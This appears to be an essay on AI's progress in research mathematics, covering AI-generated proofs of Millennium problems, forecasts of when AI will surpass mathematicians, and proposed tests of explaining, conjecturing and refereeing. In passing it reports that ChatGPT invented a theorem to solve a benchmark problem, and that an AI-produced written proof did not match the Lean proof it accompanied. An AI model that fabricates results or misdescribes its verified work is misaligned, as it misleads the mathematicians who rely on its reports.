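The Riemann hypothesis is about as convincing a test of proving theorems as there could be, because mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years. The proof is also evidence of broad knowledge. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and very few people would know all of that.

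The results of 20 November are much weaker evidence of the ability to explain proofs than of the ability to find them. Tao ranked the results by how "digested" they were. A related theorem on fluids without viscosity, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, had a human-readable proof. The Navier–Stokes paper was readable in principle but needed more work, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

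Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof with Move 37, a move by the program AlphaGo in 2016 that startled expert Go players. The comparison fits the experts' surprise better than it fits what followed, because Go players could study a single move on a board they already understood, while number theorists first have to identify the proof's main ideas.

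A readable paper that accompanies Lean code may not describe the proof that Lean checked. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written one. The Lean check therefore confirms the theorem but not the written argument.

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) worried that a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem generated mainly by AI might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He argued that this was the problem's main value, since a theoretical answer would not radically change weather or climate modelling. By this standard, a proof can fully meet the milestone and still give the field less than a slower human proof would have.

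The lack of an explanation may be temporary, however. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also made a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. If this edition needed as much text per line as the original, it would still fill about 4,400 pages, so explaining the proof will require someone to find the ideas in it as well as cut the repetition.

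Rubinstein has started writing a guide to the proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It reached 265 pages in two days. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. This is partly because people can only read so fast. Alpöge released the proof before anyone had written a good explanation, but that doesn't show that AI can't explain it.

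### The four that are left

Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than earlier successes because people had named it as a warning sign in advance, so nobody can say that AI happened to find a famous problem that suited it. This is a good argument, but OpenAI's September effort covered every open Millennium problem, and the company announced a solution to only one. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture and P versus NP remain unsolved.

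The Yang–Mills problem is about half solved. On 26 October, OpenAI announced an AI-generated construction of the quantum theory the problem asks for. A group led by the physicist David Gross reported on 10 November that the construction satisfies the Wightman axioms, a standard list of requirements for such a theory. The other half, a proof that the lightest particle has positive mass, is still open. Forecasters could again confuse two milestones here, since AI has made a breakthrough on Yang–Mills but has not solved it.

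Aaronson calls P versus NP the "Final Boss" of mathematics. In November 2025, the median forecast among 21 Metaculus forecasters was that it would be solved in September 2072. A year later, within about a week of the Riemann proof, prices on real-money markets for a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Zvi calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% had been too low. With 37 days left in 2026, he also thought the 16% price for a verified solution by the end of the year was too high and the prices for 2029 and later were too low.

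## Timelines for the whole profession and what the milestones leave out

After the November proofs, forecasters have few harder theorems left to name as milestones. But predictions about the whole profession are still open, because mathematicians also choose questions, make definitions, check each other's work and explain it. In 2025 and 2026, people's predictions for when AI would match the whole profession ranged from the end of 2026 to beyond the foreseeable future, partly because they were predicting different things.

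### The dates people give

Jacob Tsimerman gave the best-known date in July 2026, when he received the Fields Medal. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicts that AI will surpass mathematicians at their own subject "within two years", or by July 2028. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he says that AI will very shortly be superhuman "at what professional mathematicians currently do". This forecast is easier to fulfill because it covers only current work, and mathematicians could respond by doing something else. The forecast he made in his congress lecture that month is harder to fulfill because it included conjectures and insightful definitions.

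Tsimerman bases his forecast mainly on the trend in AI progress. He argues that people first said a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and then said a machine that could do contest problems would never do research. He believes his forecast enough to have stopped taking graduate students and joined OpenAI's safety team, but that doesn't show the forecast is correct.

In *Forward looking*, posted in 2026, Chenyang An made the boldest forecast, that by the end of the year AI would be better than the median professional mathematician at both writing and checking research-level proofs. The forecast is about proofs in ordinary language, not Lean, and requires good results in several fields. The post lists what would count as failure, such as demonstrations that nobody can replicate, or checkers that break down on long or unfamiliar proofs.

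The half about writing proofs has probably come true. The best First Proof score in October was nine out of ten, which is probably far above what a median professional could score, though nobody has measured that.

There is much less evidence on checking. An argues that a model able to write long, correct proofs must already be good at checking them, but a system can write bad proofs and let Lean reject them. In June, ChatGPT passed on five First Proof problems and invented a theorem to solve another. The best evidence for An is anecdotal. Readers using AI took hours to find problems in Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof, which a mathematician had been reading for months.

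In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), Jacob Hilton considered a more capable AI, one that could prove or disprove in a couple of hours anything a human mathematician could have settled in ten years. He thought this was a serious possibility within four to eight years. A reader replied with a scenario that L Rudolf L had published in February 2025, in which Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem almost entirely by AI in 2025 or 2026. The scenario named the wrong company but was otherwise close to what happened.

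Alex Kontorovich is much more doubtful. *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026) defines "math is solved" to mean that AI alone can solve any problem that AI and a person can solve together. An extended definition also requires AI to be better than people at explaining its results and choosing what to study next. Kontorovich doesn't expect AI to meet even the first definition in the foreseeable future. Thomas Koberda says it is unclear whether current AI designs could ever meet it.

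| Forecaster | What AI will be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| An, 2026 | Beat the median professional at writing and checking proofs | End of 2026 |
| Tsimerman, July 2026 | Do mathematics better than mathematicians | July 2028 |
| Hilton, 2025 | Settle in hours what would take a person up to ten years | Plausibly 2029 to 2033 |
| Kontorovich, 2026 | Solve alone whatever it can solve with human help | Not in the foreseeable future |

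The November proofs have so far prompted more discussion of credit and understanding than new forecast dates. Quanta Magazine noted that the Riemann proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, which counts against the claim that mathematics is already solved in Kontorovich's sense. But that reliance is weak evidence about 2028, since nobody knows how much longer Claude would have taken alone.

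### Hilton's case that mathematics will go first

Hilton thinks it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI will be vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. His argument has several premises, and each faces a serious objection.

Hilton starts from the fact that computers can check mathematics. Researchers needed relatively little effort to produce superhuman AI for board games and video games, where results were also easy to check. But training with a proof checker rewards only valid proofs. One reader of Hilton's post objected that mathematicians often find it harder to decide what to prove, and no checker can assess that decision. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, adds that nothing in the training favours proofs that people can read. These objections don't undermine Hilton's forecast, because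 his definition covers only proving and disproving, but that is only part of what mathematicians do.

Hilton also relies on the speed of recent progress. In four years AI had gone from struggling with grade-school mathematics to winning olympiad gold. In January 2026 Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that the gap between solving an olympiad problem and doing good research was larger than some people thought. That objection has become much less convincing since then. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, raised a better one in Understanding AI when he argued that the evidence so far is consistent both with AI going on to invent theories and with its progress stalling before then.

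To become superhuman, AI has to train on problems that people haven't solved. Hilton thinks this mainly requires AI that generates varied problems at every level of difficulty and AI that reliably translates ordinary mathematics into formal code. Another reader replied that AI might instead learn to check ordinary proofs directly, as people do. This would make superhuman mathematics easier to reach but weaken Hilton's conclusion, because the same skill might carry over to software and other work that is fairly easy to check. Hilton answered that machine learning is less robust than people, so AI would probably still need formal tools.

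Hilton also argued that other work will lag, because progress has been slower where results are hard to check, as in managing a small business. Litt disagreed that mathematics is special, because he thought the same weaknesses held AI back in research and in other jobs. If he is right, a system that overcomes these weaknesses should improve at most jobs at once. Events in 2026 seem closer to what Hilton expected, since AI solved Millennium problems while people still did most office work.

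For some jobs, companies may have to collect expensive feedback over long periods, which Hilton thinks could add a delay of two to five years or more. He deliberately set aside the possibility that AI will greatly speed up AI research, and one reader thought his estimate depended heavily on that choice. The reader argued that AI that was superhuman at every task that is easy to check could automate a lot of research engineering, and guessed that fully automating it would make AI progress about three times as fast.

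Hilton's last premise is about AI companies' revenue, which he put at around 0.01% of world output. If it grows tenfold in four years, as OpenAI projected for itself, and tenfold again in the next four, it reaches about 1% in 2033. But revenue can understate automation. If AI does a job for a tenth of the wage, revenue of 1% of world output could represent work that used to cost 10%.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, which are 22 and 19 years after Tsimerman's deadline.

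The two forecasts are compatible because AI won't have overtaken "every occupation" until it overtakes the last one. Suppose there were only 20 occupations, each with an independent 90% chance of being overtaken by 2035. The chance that AI would have overtaken all 20 by then is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real occupations aren't independent, but the panel could still expect AI to overtake mathematicians early. Since mathematics is itself a mainly non-physical occupation, the panel's dates are best read as a rough upper limit for it.

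### Which fields AI has reached

Most of the open problems given to AI come from combinatorics and number theory. Yang-Hui He attributes this to who was posing the problems and to the availability of lists like Thomas Bloom's, and he sees no pattern yet in which kinds of problem AI solves. In one of his examples, from geometry, an internal Claude model found in August 2026 that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a consistent way of describing it with complex-number coordinates. Mathematicians had wondered about this for some 80 years. The paper is about 120 pages long, and Claude also formalized the proof in Lean.

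Counting solutions by field would therefore be misleading without counting attempts. If AI solves 9% of the problems it is given in every field, and people give it 300 in combinatorics and 20 in algebraic geometry, it will solve about 27 in combinatorics and two in algebraic geometry.

The importance of a problem doesn't predict success very well either. By Yang-Hui He's count from autumn 2026, AI had solved ten of 49 FrontierMath open problems, five alone and five with people. It had solved six of the 22 rated Moderately Interesting, two of the 18 Solid Results, one of the six Major Advances and one of the three Breakthroughs. The top two categories contain few problems, but these results don't suggest that AI succeeds only on minor questions.

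Gaps remain in both the results and the tools. Claude refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, but nobody has settled the two-dimensional case, which mathematicians consider the hard one. Klainerman says that neither people nor AI can yet prove that fluid flows stay smooth outside an exceptional set of starting conditions. He thinks such a proof matters more than finding a flow that breaks down. Lean's library covers little theoretical physics, and in January it still had no definition of the Bessel function, a standard tool of the subject.

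### Will AI's ability stay uneven?

In January Litt told Epoch AI that models were better than he was at proving inequalities, where they could explore by writing code. In algebraic geometry, he said, they mostly looked for something similar in the literature and added a step or two. He called them "just not that good" at number theory, but by October AI had produced two major results in the field.

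He also argued, more generally, that the unevenness would last because there are too few different models. Mathematicians think in very different ways, so thousands of them can solve a far wider range of problems than the best one could alone. The three or four leading models, however, solved largely the same problems. For example, three models that each solve 60% of a set would together solve about 94% if their successes were independent, but only 60% if they all solved the same problems.

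New ideas are another difficulty for AI. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) quotes the view that AI owes its success to "very mature theories and textbooks", which a newly invented subject lacks. Litt gave the example of Gestalten, Peter Scholze's new kind of space. He thought a model could read the paper, but doubted that it could come to understand the new objects by playing with them, as a graduate student would, unless a company trained a new model.

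Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites a comparison of research ideas that is consistent with this. Language models' ideas covered a narrower range than those in human papers, and more of them connected or combined existing work.

Litt's forecasting record is a reason for caution about all this. In the same interview, he gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15% chance of being proved within ten years, and it was proved ten months later. He also expected that AI would not solve any Millennium problem by itself within those ten years, and OpenAI's September proof may already have shown him wrong.

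Litt did name an obstacle that people can track: models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months. Williamson also considers task length a critical measure, and cites the evaluator METR's finding that the length of tasks models can complete is growing exponentially. In November METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to about 27 hours half the time, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours, which is log₂(1,000/27), or 5.2, doublings away. At that pace models would reach 1,000-hour tasks in about 19 months, in mid-2028.

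This is almost exactly Tsimerman's deadline, but the agreement may be a coincidence. METR's tasks are mostly software, and the calculation extends the trend almost fortyfold. A six-month programming project also usually has tests that show whether each part works, while a mathematician can spend six months on an approach without learning whether it is any good.

### Choosing questions and making definitions

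People still supply nearly all the questions. According to Yang-Hui He, serious mathematicians prompted nearly all the major AI results he lists from 2026, because they knew what to ask and could recognise an answer. An amateur with school-level mathematics got AI to solve Erdős problem 1196, but that problem was already on Bloom's list.

Yang-Hui He's best example of an AI-assisted conjecture narrowly fails his Birch test. He and three colleagues used machine learning on elliptic curves and found that certain averages rise and fall in a pattern that looks like a flock of starlings. The discovery is interesting enough for the test, since number theorists are still working on these "murmurations". It fails because people steered the process, and the test requires the AI to make the discovery alone.

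AI is further behind at making definitions. In August, Collas wrote that no system yet decides which definitions are worth making or which objects deserve names. He added that nothing known prevents it and that he wouldn't bet against larger models doing it.

Klainerman is more sceptical, for two reasons. Language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that led to a new concept. Training also needs a score to optimise, and he asks what score would have led anyone to discover algebra or calculus.

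His second reason points to a weakness in Tsimerman's argument from the trend. The skills that sceptics wrongly ruled out, such as solving contest problems and proving conjectures, had reliable tests of success. Nobody has an equally good test for a definition, so AI's success with those skills may not extend to writing definitions.

A partial test might be possible, however, because a good concept often shortens many later proofs, and proof length is easy to measure in Lean. An AI system could propose a definition, rewrite 1,000 existing proofs with it, and count the lines saved. This test would reward some useful definitions but miss others, including any that are useful mainly because they raise new questions.

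### Making AI proofs readable

Terence Tao said in July that mathematics was "very, very close" to a major proof that a computer could verify but nobody could understand. The Riemann proof fitted that description four months later, though Anthropic soon shortened it from about 17 million lines to 76,000.

Shortening a proof is only part of explaining it, as Williamson found on a smaller problem. He and his colleagues connected two orderings of n objects whenever swapping two objects turns one into the other, and looked for the largest hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) in the resulting network. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to evolve computer programs, found a program overnight that built much larger hypercubes than they had seen. The mathematicians then spent several days working out why the program worked.

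The result was a natural construction whose dimension grows like n log n. This is close to the best possible. A hypercube of dimension d has 2^d corners and there are only n! orderings, so the dimension can't exceed log₂(n!), which grows at the same rate. For ten objects, the limit is 21. People had to find the idea that made the program's hypercubes simple.

Mathematicians can sometimes explain an AI proof quickly. On 9 July OpenAI released a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, about covering a network with loops, and Williamson cites an exposition by Sang-il Oum from the same month. Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his August results with Levent Alpöge, who had used AI, to Tao in half an hour on the phone. Gamburd contrasts this with OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. Soon after its release, nobody was known to have read it in full.

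Mathematicians also write proofs that are very hard to read. Klainerman helped prove that certain black holes are stable, in papers that total well over 2,000 pages, and says he can think of no more important goal than a shorter, more conceptual proof. A fair comparison would therefore use typical papers by both AI and mathematicians, rather than compare AI's longest proof with a good textbook.

### Is understanding the product?

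Collas calls human understanding the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs its "residue". Machines can now produce theorems and proofs easily, but each person who learns the subject has to develop that understanding anew. He worries that universities will pay for what they can count and stop training people who can absorb the results. Timothy Gowers similarly fears a vast literature that no community of experts understands.

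This is a strong argument about what mathematics is for, but it isn't a forecast of AI's ability. Collas defines understanding as human, so by that definition no machine could produce it alone, however capable. An AI system might still explain mathematics better than any professor. Litt imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them, and thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and get straight to work.

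Williamson expects rapid progress, even though he considers understanding an excellent approximation to what mathematicians want. He calls it wishful thinking to suppose that AI companies will soon lose interest in mathematics and leave the profession much as it was.

Klainerman predicts that people will keep the central creative work even if AI takes over proving. In October he said such a takeover was far from present reality, and a month later AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He could still be right about developing concepts, where AI has produced no comparable result.

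Yu Deng, who also received a Fields Medal in July, expects AI to handle technical details while mathematicians come up with the theories. He said at a press conference covered by Understanding AI that as AI improves, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Mathematicians have done this before, with arithmetic and algebra. But allowing such redefinition makes his forecast very hard to prove wrong, because mathematicians can call anything AI learns to do a technical detail.

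Yang-Hui He is neutral. He argues that solving open problems already takes creativity, so he sees no reason why solving enough of them couldn't add up to a new field.

### Tests for the missing skills

Mathematicians have proposed several tests of these skills, and Gamburd describes two. Gowers asks for theorems that AI proves by new and surprising methods which, in hindsight, seem beautiful and natural. Peter Sarnak's "AlphaZero Test" is whether an AI system can settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its statement alone, without outside data or theory. He expects it to fail, because the known proof depends on theories that mathematicians built up over decades. Success would be astonishing, but failure would be weak evidence about how AI compares with mathematicians, because a person working alone would almost certainly fail too.

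| Skill | Proposed test | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refereeing | AI against randomly chosen professionals at finding errors (An) | No public comparison |
| Explaining | Specialists mark AI's exposition (First Proof) | Yes, in October 2026 |
| Conjecturing | Birch test | Informally, and no major AI conjecture has passed |
| Inventing methods | Experts judge whether a new method seems natural (Gowers) | Not systematically |
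| Building theory | AlphaZero Test (Sarnak) | Apparently not |
| Working without people | The same problems for AI alone and for AI with a mathematician | Not under equal conditions |

The last row describes an experiment based on Koberda and Kontorovich's definition. In chess, teams of a person and a computer used to compete, until the person's changes to the computer's moves mostly made the team lose. Mathematicians could test whether their field has reached the same point by giving half of a set of open problems to AI alone and the other half to AI with a specialist, on equal budgets. The five FrontierMath problems that people and AI solved together suggest that people still help, but nobody knows whether AI alone would have solved them with more time.

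Refereeing would be the easiest to test now. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from its release of 722 papers and repaired 14, so the original versions contain at least 17 faulty proofs. Organisers could give a sample of the originals to AI systems and to mathematicians who hadn't seen the corrections. They would have to count both the errors found and the false alarms. If each faulty proof was in a different paper, a referee who approved everything would be right about nearly 98% of the papers. With 17 known errors, a detection rate near 50% would have a standard error of 12 percentage points, so the test could show a large difference between AI and people but not a small one.

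Human understanding of AI proofs is harder to measure, but Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, has started collecting data on it. Quanta Magazine reports that Hexagon requires contributors to disclose how much of a paper's text AI wrote and how much of it they understand themselves.
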